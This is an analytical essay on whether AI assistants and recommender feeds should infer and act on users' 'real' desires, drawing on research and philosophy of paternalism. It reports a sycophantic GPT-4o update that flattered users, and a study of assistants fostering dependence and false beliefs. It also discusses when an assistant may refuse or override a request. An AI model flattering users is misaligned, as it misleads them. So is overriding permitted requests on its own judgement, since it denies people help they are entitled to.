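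Governments have also begun to look at particular features. Allcott and colleagues cite the European Commission's preliminary finding in 2026 that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act. A New York law bars platforms from giving algorithmic feeds to users under 18 without a parent's consent. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google were negligent in designing their platforms, and awarded $6 million in damages.

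These cases depend on whether a feature is addictive or merely engaging, and both kinds keep people watching longer. Allcott and colleagues suggest that a feature is addictive if users would prefer not to have it when choosing in advance, even though they use it in the moment. An engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more time. A company could test this by asking a random sample of users each Sunday whether they want clips to play automatically in the coming week, and then following their answers. If Ana switched autoplay off every Sunday but kept picking kitchen clips one at a time, the company would have good reason to think that she likes the clips but dislikes having them play automatically.

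## Whether an AI assistant can find out what its user really wants

Ana's app can learn how she wants to use it from a weekly question about autoplay, but it still has to guess why she watches any particular clip. An assistant can ask her when she makes a request. When she pastes in ten sentences and writes "do these for me", it can find out in a few seconds whether she wants to earn the certificate or learn the language.

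The assistant still has to decide whether to believe Ana, just as a recommender has to decide when to trust a click. If she is embarrassed by how little she has learned, she might say that she only needs the certificate. The wording of the assistant's question can also influence her answer, as it could in a survey. "Do you want to learn this properly, or shall I just do it for you?" makes the second option sound lazy. A feed can change what Ana wants by forming habits. An assistant can also change it by giving her reasons, and she may come to describe herself in its words.

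### Four replies to one request

The assistant could just translate all ten sentences. It could ask Ana what she wants from the course. It could translate the sentences and mention that she once said she wanted to speak Portuguese. Or it could offer hints instead of translations.

Suppose Ana wants either finished answers or practice, and a score of 100 means a reply serves her as well as any reply could. The scores below are invented. The scores for asking her which she wants assume that she answers accurately and then gets the right help, and they include a ten-point deduction for the delay.

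| Reply | If she wants the answers | If she wants to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 100 | 20 |
| Comply and mention the course | 98 | 60 |
| Ask about her aim | 90 | 90 |
| Decline and offer hints | 20 | 100 |

If p is the chance that she wants to learn, the average score of each reply is:

(1 − p) × first score + p × second score

Complying is best if p is below about 5 percent, complying with a mention is best from there to 21 percent, asking is best from 21 to 87.5 percent, and declining is best above that. Asking is best over such a wide range because a short question lowers the score much less than a wrong guess does. But if this is the fifth question of the evening and both scores for asking fall to 70, asking is never the best reply. The assistant should then comply with a mention up to about 66 percent and decline above that.

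The assistant also needs evidence about p. It can reasonably comply without comment if Ana is a teacher who needs an answer key, or if she already speaks Portuguese and her employer insists on the certificate. Most people who paste in exercises want answers, but this is weaker evidence because it is about other people.

Asking Ana makes sense when the evidence is mixed, her reply would change what the assistant does, and she hasn't already answered. Asking once at the start of the course would be better than asking every Tuesday.

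When Ana has a real deadline but has said before that she wants to talk to people in Lisbon, it makes sense for the assistant to do what she asks and mention that aim. It could give her the translations and offer to go through the difficult ones the next day. It should mention her aim only once, preferably in her own words, since a reminder with every answer would become nagging.

Declining requires the most evidence. A prediction that Ana will regret having the answers isn't enough, because she may know something about tonight that the assistant doesn't. An earlier instruction from Ana, such as "If I ask for finished answers on a weeknight, give me hints," would be much better. It would work like the limit she sets on her app. If the exercises were part of an exam, the assistant would have a separate reason to decline, based on the exam's rules rather than on what Ana wants. Without such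 an instruction or rule, even a correct guess about her aim wouldn't settle whether the assistant may override her request, and she could paste the exercises into another assistant anyway.

### Building a reward model from a conversation

One question may be enough for a set of exercises, but an assistant that works for Ana all year would have to predict her judgements in situations she hasn't discussed. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested a way to learn such judgements through dialogue. The system uses a chatbot as an interviewer, as Moral Graph Elicitation did, but it builds a separate reward model for each person instead of combining everyone's answers.

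In the first study, 21 participants watched a blue computer-controlled character and three grey ones on a small grid of orchards. The blue character could pick apples or collect rubbish, and could stray into the others' orchards. Participants had to teach the system what they meant by respectful behaviour. The procedure had four steps:

1. The system grouped recorded episodes by similarity and showed the participant a typical one from each group. She said whether the blue character was respectful and why.
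2. A language model, GPT-3.5, guessed which features she was relying on and suggested others. She explained whether each one mattered, and could revise her first judgements if she had changed her mind.
3. The system looked through a second set of episodes for the one it was least sure about and asked her to judge that.
4. A language model then used the whole conversation to predict whether she would call a new episode respectful.

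For the third step, the system calculated its uncertainty from the probabilities it gave to the two possible labels:

Uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

Suppose the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05 for one episode, and 0.55 and 0.45 for another. The uncertainty is 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so the system asks about the second. An assistant that worked this way wouldn't keep asking Ana whether she wants her spelling corrected, but it might ask about her exercises.

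After the dialogue, each participant labelled 50 episodes. The personal reward models predicted these labels with an average accuracy of 68 percent, where guessing would score about 50. A similar system that collected judgements and explanations but left out the reflective dialogue scored 59 percent. In a second study, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it couldn't avoid harming someone. The reflective system scored 65 percent and the simpler one 53 percent, though with so few people the average gain could plausibly be from 4 to 27 points.

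The first study also shows why one reward model may not suit everyone. Participants used 12 features in all to judge respect. One person cared only about whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features. A conventional model trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing. People agreed more about the car, where a conventional model trained on 30 labels from one person reached 79 percent. A designer who can collect 30 labels may therefore not need the dialogue, which used only six examples.

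An accuracy of 68 percent would be useful for deciding what to ask Ana, but much too low to justify refusing her requests. The improvement is also hard to interpret, because several participants changed their idea of respect after the system suggested features they hadn't considered, and they labelled the test episodes only afterwards. The system may have learned what they already thought, or it may have led them to adopt a definition that made their labels easier to predict.

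A participant who had never thought about the rubbish might be glad that the system mentioned it, so changing someone's mind this way isn't necessarily a fault. To test whether the dialogue uncovers people's standards or supplies them, researchers could have people label the episodes before the dialogue, straight after it and a month later. They could also have the system suggest irrelevant features, such as whether the character moves left more often than right. If people adopted these as readily as relevant ones, the dialogue would be supplying their standards.

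### Why a thumbs-up can mislead

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model much more flattering. The updated model praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In May, it explained that it had combined several changes that each looked helpful on their own. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users in a trial before the release had seemed to like the new version, though some of OpenAI's expert testers felt it was slightly off.

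This could happen without anyone at OpenAI wanting a flattering model. Suppose the assistant finishes Ana's exercises and tells her that delegating them shows how well she manages her time. She might give a thumbs-up that evening and feel annoyed the next morning, but the training data would contain only the first reaction. If many users behave like this, training on their ratings will favour whatever pleases people when they rate it, even if it annoys them later.

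The withdrawal was a single episode, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for a similar pattern in a much larger set of conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. It calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Conversations rarely show what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that one of these things could happen, such as an assistant confirming a delusion or a user asking it to make all her decisions about a relationship.

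The researchers used Claude models to screen and rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of them. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

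In some of these conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users over 50 or more exchanges, including emojis, and advised them on how many hours to wait before replying. Users often sent the messages almost unchanged. Some later told Claude they regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs, often expressions of regret, that they had acted against their values. But they were above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because those users hadn't noticed that the beliefs were false.

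These results fit the lesson of the GPT-4o update, but they don't show whether the same people who approved later felt regret. The low ratings from regretful users are also unsurprising, since regret was one of the signs used to place their conversations in that group. A user who regretted a message a week later but never told Claude would look satisfied. Some users may also have had good reason to approve. Someone who finds it exhausting to write to her landlord may be happy to let Claude do it, and still be happy about it a year later.

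Developers don't have to train on raw ratings, so the researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and let the reward model choose among them. Choosing from more answers barely changed how common disempowering replies were, so the reward model neither favoured them, as users' ratings might have, nor steered the assistant away from them.

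Another Claude model produced most of the study's ratings. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and one level separates "mild" from "moderate". The broad differences between topics are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

The method would also probably miss Ana's case. Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars may have lost nothing she needs. By the same reasoning, whether finished exercises harm Ana depends on why she is taking the course. Her reason might not appear in the conversation, which might consist only of ten translated sentences and the word "perfect".

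The study cites *HumanAgencyBench*, a 2025 test of how often an assistant's behaviour supports human agency. Any such test faces the same difficulty, because scoring a reply to Ana requires an assumption about whether she would rather have answers or practice. The study also cites a randomised trial, which found that people readily followed personal advice from an AI but were no better off for it. This kind of evidence is more useful because the researchers looked at people's lives as well as their conversations.

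### What developers tell their assistants

Developers also write down how they want their assistants to behave. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, distinguishes a user's immediate desires from her final goals. It also asks Claude to respect her right to make decisions about her own life and to consider her long-term wellbeing. For example, a user who asks Claude to fix one bug in a program probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs without necessarily fixing them. If she wants the first bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should do it her way.

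The passage on reliance comes closest to Ana's case: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, a user may want working code without wanting to learn how to write it. Anthropic adds that this changes if the person has said she wants to improve her own abilities. So if Ana has told Claude she wants to speak Portuguese, Claude has a reason not to simply give her the answers. The passage doesn't specify which of the other three replies Claude should choose.

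What Ana "would endorse on reflection" is an idealised preference, which raises the usual questions of how long she reflects, what she knows and what mood she is in. Anthropic lets Claude decide these, and which assumptions about her aims are reasonable. But it warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

Anthropic says it generally prefers judgement to strict rules because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, though it admits that judgement is harder to predict and check. Without a rule about coursework, for example, Claude might give Ana the answers on Monday but ask about her goals on Tuesday, and she would find it hard to show that either reply was a mistake.

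OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In versions from 2025, OpenAI told its models to consider the intention behind a request as well as its literal wording, to avoid flattery, and not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda. The rule against flattery was already there when OpenAI released the April update, so writing it down wasn't enough.

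*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced in March a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. Such tests can catch flattery fairly easily, because people can usually recognise it when they read it. But to check whether a model has understood the intention behind Ana's "do these for me", somebody would already have to know that intention.

### Four layers and five limits

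Ana may have several intentions at once. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide people's preferences into four layers:

- *Short-term wants*, such as Ana's wish to be rid of the exercises tonight.
- *Instrumental goals*, such as passing the course.
- *Identity*, which includes lasting commitments, such as being someone who finishes what she starts.
- *Values*, such as friendship with people from other places.

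They place Frankfurt's higher-order desires in the third layer. But they don't treat any one layer as the real Ana, and they expect all four to change over time, partly because of the assistant. They call asking about a preference "itself an intervention in preference formation". Their paper is a proposal without experiments, and most of it is about how far an assistant may go in changing the person it serves.

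They propose five limits, which they call "meta-preferences", meaning constraints on the system, not a person's preferences about her own preferences. An assistant should avoid setting the layers against each other, and it should act in ways the person will still endorse at the end of the period. It should limit how far and how fast it shifts her preferences, and it shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

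The last two limits have fairly clear implications for the exercises. If Ana wants finished answers because she thinks adults can't learn languages, the assistant should tell her they can. If it doesn't know her aim, it could put hints first and the translations further down the page, so she can stop reading whenever she likes. This is often better than any of the four replies, though on a bad evening she would scroll straight to the translations.

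The limit on influence is harder to apply. Kanwal and Tran compare how a person's preferences develop with the assistant to how they would develop under another arrangement, called the *baseline*. They add up the differences over time and require the total to stay within a budget. In this invented example, the numbers are Ana's interest in Portuguese out of 10.

| Month | With the assistant | Left alone | With a human tutor |
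|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The assistant's total influence is 0 + 2 + 4 = 6 compared with leaving Ana alone, but 0 compared with a human tutor. If the budget is 3, the same behavior breaks the limit on the first comparison and meets it on the second. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the context and suggest a tutor as a standard for education. That is sensible for Ana, who signed up for a course, but somebody has to choose the baseline before the formula is useful.

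### Counsel and manipulation

The limit on influence exists partly because an assistant could easily cheat the test of later endorsement, just as a feed could win Ana's approval with clips about the joys of doing nothing. After six months, she might approve of an assistant that kept telling her clever people delegate, or of one that encouraged her to study, so her approval alone can't show which of them treated her well.

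Assistants can't entirely avoid influencing people's goals. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment in which an opinionated language model changed the opinions people expressed in their texts, though it was only helping them write. Being strictly cautious about this influence doesn't work well either. Kanwal and Tran discuss a rule from Micah Carroll and colleagues that allows an assistant to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, and little else would. An assistant that followed the rule couldn't even encourage Ana to keep studying if she might one day come to think the course was a waste of time.

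How an assistant influences Ana matters more than how much. If it tells her that people forget most of what they don't practise, she can check the claim, disagree, and still get her answers. If it puts the same point in a guilt-inducing reminder timed for ten at night, when she is most tired, she has less chance to consider it, and the reminder might stop working if she knew the reason for the timing. Advice usually still works when the person knows the reason for it. Checking whether influence would still work in that case is a good test but an incomplete one, because flattery often works on people who know they are being flattered.

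An assistant that encourages Ana to delegate more may be serving a company that charges by use, which is another reason to be suspicious of its advice. But a tutor also earns more if Ana keeps taking lessons, and the tutor may still be right to advise her to continue.

Tomás's case is more difficult because even honest counsel might change the kind of man he wants to be. Suppose he asks an assistant to help him stop watching dance videos. Sharma and colleagues think each person must discover his own values, and that an AI which substitutes its own judgement may disempower him even when it is trying to help. They would have the assistant help Tomás clarify his values. But if it only helps him express what he already believes, he may end up with a more eloquent version of his father's view. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences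 reflect harm such as discrimination.

The assistant could ask Tomás what he thinks he would lose if he stopped dancing, and mention that many men he might admire have danced. It could also help him set up the block if he still wants it. Raising these points would influence him, but he could answer either way. Telling him that he is obviously a dancer whose father has damaged him would leave him less room to disagree. It would also resemble the confident verdicts on users' partners and relatives in the Claude study.

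An assistant with a memory could record where each of a user's stated aims came from. The note "Wants to speak Portuguese" is good evidence if Ana said it before the assistant offered any view. If the assistant suggested it in March and she agreed, the note should include that, and she should be able to read and delete it. The assistant would then have less reason to cite the note when she next asks for ten finished sentences.

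## Whether weighing another person's desires is paternalistic

An assistant can form a view of what Ana wants, tell her that view, arrange her options or override her choice. It has formed a view if it keeps a note that she wants to speak Portuguese. When she pastes in her exercises, it tells her that view if it mentions the course, arranges her options if it puts hints above the translations, and overrides her choice if it refuses to translate. Ana's app could likewise infer that she would rather study, show her a message about it, move the lessons up the feed or hide the clips.

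An act is *paternalistic* if it interferes with a person or steers her, for her own good and without her consent. Forming a view of what Ana wants does neither, and telling her that view is harmless unless it turns into nagging. Arranging her options can be paternalistic, and overriding her choice usually is.

Some liberals object even to forming a view about another person's desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an idea of respect that requires governments to take people's choices at face value and deliberately ignore any internal obstacles they may face. This is a good rule for a tax office, but it suits a recommender less well, because a recommender can't rank anything without some guess about its user. Ana would also be annoyed by an assistant that ignored what she had told it. Still, this idea of respect explains why she might dislike a company keeping a file on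 her "true" desires, even if nobody acted on it.

### Berlin and the "real" self

Isaiah Berlin was most worried about overriding people's desires. *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1959) describes how the harmless wish to be one's own master can end up justifying tyranny. A person notices that her passions sometimes control her, so she thinks of herself as divided into a higher self that reasons and a lower self that follows impulses, and she calls the higher one her "real" self. Somebody else then claims to know what this real self wants and forces her to do it. He can say he has set her free, since she is only doing what she really wants. In some versions the real self is a larger group, such as a nation or a church, whose members supposedly share its will.

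Berlin accepts that governments may sometimes coerce people for the sake of something like public health, which those people would pursue themselves if they were better informed, and that coercion may occasionally benefit them. But he refuses to say that they have therefore chosen it. He calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what people would choose if they were different with what they actually choose.

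Berlin's objection is a serious problem for anyone who calls an idealised preference a person's real will. Berlin could accept a helper telling Yudkowsky's Fred that the diamond is in box B, and perhaps even handing him the box. He would object if the helper claimed that Fred had asked for box B.

The difference affects how a company may describe its feed. Suppose Ana's app hides clips after nine. If the company tells her "We think you'll be better off without these", she can reply that she has had a terrible day and the company is wrong. If it tells her "Here is what you really want", her complaint sounds like one more impulse from her lower self. The company has to justify hiding the clips in either case, but it acknowledges this only in the first message.

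*Isaiah Berlin and Feminism* (Crowder, 2024) denies that Berlin simply rejected positive liberty, although people often read him as its opponent. *Defending Isaiah Berlin's Distinctions between Negative and Positive Freedoms* (Dimova-Cookson) cites Berlin's later explanation that the political consequences of positive liberty troubled him more than the idea itself. He admitted that negative liberty has bad consequences too, such as an uncontrolled market economy.

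### Does anyone else know better?

Taylor argues that people can be wrong about which of their purposes matter, but he denies that this premise supports Berlin's tyrant, who would welcome it. He says that people who know us well and are wiser than we are may be able to advise us, but that no official body could have a doctrine or technique for putting everyone on the right path, because any general technique will fail if people differ in what fulfils them.

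This is a good reply about ministries, but it is weaker against a company that observes millions of people, because a recommender doesn't need a single doctrine for everyone. It can make different predictions for Ana and her sister, and it has data from more of Ana's evenings than most of her friends have spent with her. Taylor also can't dismiss this case on the ground that the company is private, because *What's wrong with negative liberty* begins by describing negative theories as concerned with interference by corporations and private persons as well as governments.

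But the company can predict Ana's behaviour without knowing her purposes. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, her viewing history fits many accounts of what she wants, so the company has to add its own assumptions. A friend has to make assumptions too, but Ana can argue with a friend about them.

Even a system that understood Ana better than she does would often be wrong to overrule her. Suppose that each evening either the clips or the course would serve her better. Ana picks correctly on 80 percent of evenings and the system on 85 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. These invented figures give:

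System right, Ana wrong = 0.85 × 0.20 = 17 percent of evenings

Ana right, system wrong = 0.80 × 0.15 = 12 percent of evenings

Ana and the system disagree on 29 of every 100 evenings, and Ana is right on 12 of them. If the system overrode her whenever they disagreed, about 41 percent of its overrides would be mistakes. It would still help slightly more often than it harmed, so a designer who cared only about results might approve. But the designer would first have to show that the system was right on 85 percent of evenings, and nobody has a record of the correct answers. If the system only alerted Ana to the disagreement, she could combine its information about her habits with what she knew about her day.

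A company's mistakes also affect many more people than a friend's. With 100 million users like Ana, those overrides would be wrong 12 million times an evening. Berlin recalls the French liberal Benjamin Constant, who thought the main danger was the amount of power, whoever held it, and that some power was too great for anyone to hold.

### A libertarian objection

*O que há de errado com a liberdade positiva?* ("What is wrong with positive liberty?") argues that Taylor's account leads to the problems Berlin described. Doyle (2020), in *A Defense Against Attacks on Negative Liberty*, makes a similar case from a libertarian point of view. For Taylor, a person is free only if she acts on her more important desires. Doyle says this is normally called discipline or willpower, and that a free person can exercise it or not. He adds that Taylor can't let a person decide for herself which desires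 are important, because she might get it wrong, as Charles Manson did. The standard must then come from outside her, and freedom becomes doing what somebody else prescribes.

Doyle moves too quickly from the possibility of error to an outside standard, since Ana can find some of her mistakes by her own standards. But he is right to keep freedom separate from living well. He allows that a government might sometimes be right to promote virtue, as long as it admits that people probably lose some freedom. The designers of an app that hid Ana's clips should likewise admit that she probably loses some freedom.

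Another of Doyle's examples applies to arranging. Taylor had used traffic lights as an example of a trivial restriction. Doyle imagines a light that people have to wait for before every step, and thinks anyone would give up freedom of religion to escape it. One suggestion at the top of a feed is like an ordinary traffic light. But the fictional company in the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues makes suggestions all day long about what its users should do next, and a designer couldn't defend that by pointing out how gentle each suggestion was.

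### Christman: how a desire came about

John Christman, who judges a desire by how the person came to have it, tries to keep positive freedom without giving anyone the authority that Berlin feared. Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, says that a desire is a person's own if it meets four conditions, which are roughly these:

1. She was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed.
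2. She didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it.
3. Her lack of resistance wasn't due to something that clouds reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress, unless she freely chose to expose herself to it.
4. Her reflection and the desires that result from it contain no obvious inconsistencies.

Suppose Ana's craving for clips grew because each one started automatically, and she would have turned autoplay off if she had understood its effect on her. The craving then fails the second condition. An enthusiasm for Portuguese could also fail if an assistant had produced it with guilt-inducing reminders, so the test doesn't favour worthy desires over silly ones.

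Christman replies to Berlin that nobody else could use such a test to coerce people. An official who wanted to overrule Ana for being irrational would have to know her beliefs and desires better than she does, which Christman considers practically impossible. This argument was more convincing in 1991. An assistant with a year of Ana's messages might notice that she says adults can't learn languages but is paying for a language course. However, the inconsistency doesn't show whether she should give up the belief or the course, so the assistant has a reason to point it out and no reason to resolve it for her.

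Christman also considers a stricter version, in which a person acts freely only if her beliefs fit the evidence. Someone with better information could then stop her without making her less free. He thinks most liberals would accept this, since even John Stuart Mill would stop a man from unknowingly stepping onto a faulty bridge. Mill's example assumes there is no time to warn the man. An assistant about to send Ana's savings to a fraudster is in a similar position, and should pause the payment until she has seen the warning. Mill's example doesn't apply to information about verbs, because the assistant always has time to tell her.

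His account is less helpful in Tomás's case. An app could show him the alternatives he needs to know about, such as men who dance, but he has blocked those videos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar problem for governments. Even if a government does no more than pay to widen people's options, citizens may object that they would have spent the money on something else.

### Better off "as judged by themselves"

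In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend steering people with *nudges*, which predictably change what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing what it costs. Their example is a school cafeteria, where somebody has to decide which food to put at eye level. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard is meant to prevent the person arranging the food from imposing her own tastes.

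The answer depends on when people judge whether they are better off. Joe thinks he is better off with the cake when he is at the counter, but not when he is at the mirror. Sunstein later accepted that the standard doesn't identify one nudge as right if people would be content with whatever a nudge led them to choose. He thinks it works better when people already have a clear preference or know they have a problem with self-control. Ana's limit is such a case. Tomás judges today that he is better off with the block, but after a year of dancing he might be just as sure that he was better off without it.

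Defenders of nudging can reply that Ana's feed already steers her. Putting the kitchen clip first is as much a decision as putting the verb lesson first, though Sunny, the fictional chief executive in the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues, insists that his platform is neutral because its algorithms are based only on "pure mathematics and user behaviour". Any order will influence Ana, so the objection that she is being steered is no reason to prefer an engagement-driven feed.

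It would be odd to call that feed paternalistic, though, since the company doesn't rank clips by engagement for Ana's own good. She might prefer it that way, because some people would rather deal with a salesman, whose motives they understand, than with someone who thinks he knows how they should live. The reply shows that weighing her desires needn't steer her more than the feed already does, but she may still want to know who chose what she is steered toward.

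Arranging a very large feed can also come close to overriding a person's desires. If Ana watches 60 clips an hour, she would need about 167 hours to reach the ten-thousandth. A company could put every clip she likes below that point and truthfully say that it had forbidden nothing. A nudge leaves her free only if she can easily get past it, for example by tapping once to see the clips she likes first.

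### Observers see their own values

Anyone who judges what Ana really wants may be influenced by what they would like her to want. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe tested this in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). In one study, people read about someone whose behaviour had changed and judged whether the new behaviour reflected his true self. They were more likely to say so if they thought the change was morally good, as when a cruel man became kind. If a kind man became cruel, they tended to think something had led him astray.

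A second study included changes in behaviour that liberals and conservatives judge differently. Participants tended to see the true self in the behaviour that fitted their own values. A third study asked about a man whose beliefs conflicted with his feelings. In one version he believed that homosexuality was wrong but was attracted to men. In another he believed it was acceptable but had negative feelings about same-sex couples. Participants' judgements about his true self followed their own moral views, whether those views favoured his beliefs or his feelings.

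The results don't show that nobody has a true self. The participants were also judging strangers from a few sentences, and someone who has known Ana for years has more evidence. But the raters who help train AI models, much like the participants, judge strangers from little information.

Suppose raters read Tomás's request for help with his block and choose between two replies, one that encourages him to dance and one that strengthens the block. If 70 percent prefer encouragement, a reward model of the usual kind will score that reply about 0.85 points higher. If the company instead hires raters in his father's town and only 30 percent prefer it, the model will score it about 0.85 points lower, even though Tomás's request is the same. Adding more raters would give a more precise estimate of what each group prefers, but not a more accurate measure of what Tomás wants.

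The moral graph has a similar weakness, because strangers decide whether a character in a story has become wiser. Readers' judgments of Tomás have it too, since most readers will feel sure that the dancer is the real Tomás and would feel just as sure with much less evidence.

A designer can reduce the problem by asking raters for predictions that can be checked later. For example, "Will Tomás ask to remove the block within a month?" has an answer that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of dancing. The company could also ask each rater separately whether dancing is good for people, and see how well her answer predicts what she says about Tomás. If it predicts this almost perfectly, her judgment of Tomás gives the company very little information about him.

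### When Ana wants her limit lifted

On Tuesday, Ana reaches her twenty-minute limit and asks the app for more time. She set the limit herself, so the app can enforce it without any theory of what she really wants. In the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues, one of the executives suggests that the company do something like this for everyone, by helping people reflect on their lives and then letting them choose their own nudges.

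Ana's consent makes the limit much easier to defend, but she still loses some freedom on Tuesday. Berlin points out that a man who sells himself into slavery is no less a slave. He also says that people may willingly give up freedom for something else they value, but that "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed". Ana is giving up some of Tuesday's freedom to sleep and learn verbs, which may be a good trade even though it doesn't make her freer.

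How far Ana's consent reaches depends on what she expected on Sunday. She knew she would want more clips on Tuesday, which is why she set the limit, so just wanting them is no reason to lift it. If her sister has just sent a video from hospital, the reason for the limit doesn't apply. The case is harder if she has had a terrible day. If she wrote on Sunday, "Don't believe me when I say I need this", the app has her instruction to keep the limit. If she didn't, it would be reasonable to make her wait ten minutes and then let her continue, as some participants in the phone experiment could.

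The consequences matter too. If an app wrongly holds Ana to her limit, she misses an evening's amusement, and she can change the limit on Sunday. A year-long limit with no way out would be much worse, even if she had asked for it, because she might regret it by February. Companies shouldn't offer such a limit on something as ordinary as a feed. If Ana wants one anyway, she can ask her sister to keep the password, since her sister will know when to give it back.

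By the same reasoning, Tomás can keep his block, though that conclusion is uncomfortable. He asked for it, and if the app secretly removed it, the company would be claiming to know his real self better than he does. The app can occasionally ask whether he still wants the block, and should remove it without argument if he says no. His consent rules out one complaint against the company, but it doesn't make his father's lesson any better.

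### When someone can no longer explain the change

Ana can explain on Tuesday why she set the limit, even while asking the app to lift it. But people with dementia may lose the ability to understand what they used to care about. In the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2024), the philosopher Andrew Franklin-Hall describes Ms. Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and lives at home with help. She greatly enjoys giving family heirlooms to neighbours and friends, though keeping them in the family used to mean a lot to her. When her daughter Claire reminds her of this, she jokes and changes the subject.

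Philosophers disagree about which of her values bear on what is good for her:

| View | What counts for Ms. Bell |
|---|---|
| Rebecca Dresser | Only what she can care about now |
| Ronald Dworkin | Her former values, once she has lost her sense of her life as a whole |
| Agnieszka Jaworska | Her present values, as long as she still values or cares about anything |
| Andrew Franklin-Hall | Her present concerns, and also any former value that she can no longer understand |

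Dworkin distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as having pleasant experiences, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a life good by the person's own convictions. When someone can no longer form a view of her whole life, Dworkin relies on the convictions she had before. Jaworska replies that people can value things without such a view. In her early work, they need only be able to say why something is worthwhile and recognise that they might be wrong. Later she argued that lasting emotional attachment is enough.

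Franklin-Hall finds a strange consequence in Jaworska's position. Suppose Ms. Bell stops caring about the heirlooms at 85 but still cares about making people happy, and by 88 cares about nothing in Jaworska's sense. Keeping the heirlooms in the family would then stop being good for her at 85 and become good for her again at 88. He thinks it more plausible that the old value matters throughout or not at all.

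Franklin-Hall's own view depends on whether a person is *answerable* for giving up a value, that is, whether it makes sense to ask her why she changed her mind. He imagines Don, who wanted to stay a bachelor, became a husband and father, and is now very happy. Don may find his old attitude alien, but he can still understand its appeal, so his present values have replaced it. Ms. Bell didn't reconsider her commitment to the heirlooms, because the disease took away her understanding of it. Franklin-Hall therefore treats the commitment as still hers, while also considering the pleasure she takes in giving.

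This is better than choosing one Ms. Bell and ignoring the other. Claire could put away the few objects that mattered most and leave her mother plenty to give to the neighbours. But it is often hard to tell whether somebody has rejected a value or can no longer understand it, and Ms. Bell's jokes are consistent with both. Franklin-Hall also considers only what is good for Ms. Bell and sets aside her right to run her own life, so even if he is correct, Claire may not be entitled to take the heirlooms off the shelf.

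Franklin-Hall suggests weighing Ms. Bell's former and present values by imagining her as she was just before her illness, watching her present life and sympathising with what she cares about now. The result is an idealised preference, and it may come from whoever does the imagining rather than from Ms. Bell. Franklin-Hall would also discount a former value that was unreasonable enough, such as contempt for old people, so observers' own values would again affect the result.

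Suppose Tomás's father develops dementia, moves into a care home and starts dancing whenever music plays. Dancing delights him, and he no longer understands why he once thought it shameful. A care assistant choosing the music could easily decide that he should dance. Now suppose another resident, a vegetarian for sixty years, asks for ham. Many people who would let the father dance would hesitate over the ham, although neither man still understands a value he held for most of his life. There may be good reasons to treat the two men differently, such as the value of keeping a promise to oneself about animals, but approving of dancing isn't one of them.

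These cases don't justify overruling Ana, because on Tuesday she understands what she wanted on Sunday, and the app can ask her. Her Tuesday wish may be only a temporary lapse that hasn't replaced her plan to study, but that alone wouldn't give the company the right to enforce the plan.

### Which safeguard answers which objection

The objections apply to different acts, so a single safeguard can't answer all of them.

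| Safeguard | Objection it answers | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Nobody gave the system permission to steer or stop her | She may have agreed under pressure, or without foreseeing Tuesday |
| Visibility | The company presents its own judgement as her real will | She may see the judgement and be unable to change it |
| Easy reversal | The system may be wrong about her | A limit that she can lift at once may not help her |
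| Independence from profit | The company gains from what it says she wants | A disinterested judge may still see his own values in her |

If the system only forms a view of Ana, the most important safeguard is letting her see it, for example in a note she can read and delete. When the system tells her its view, she also needs to know whether the company earns more if she accepts it. An arrangement should be easy to undo, and a company that wants to override her should need her specific consent, except in an emergency like the fraudulent payment.

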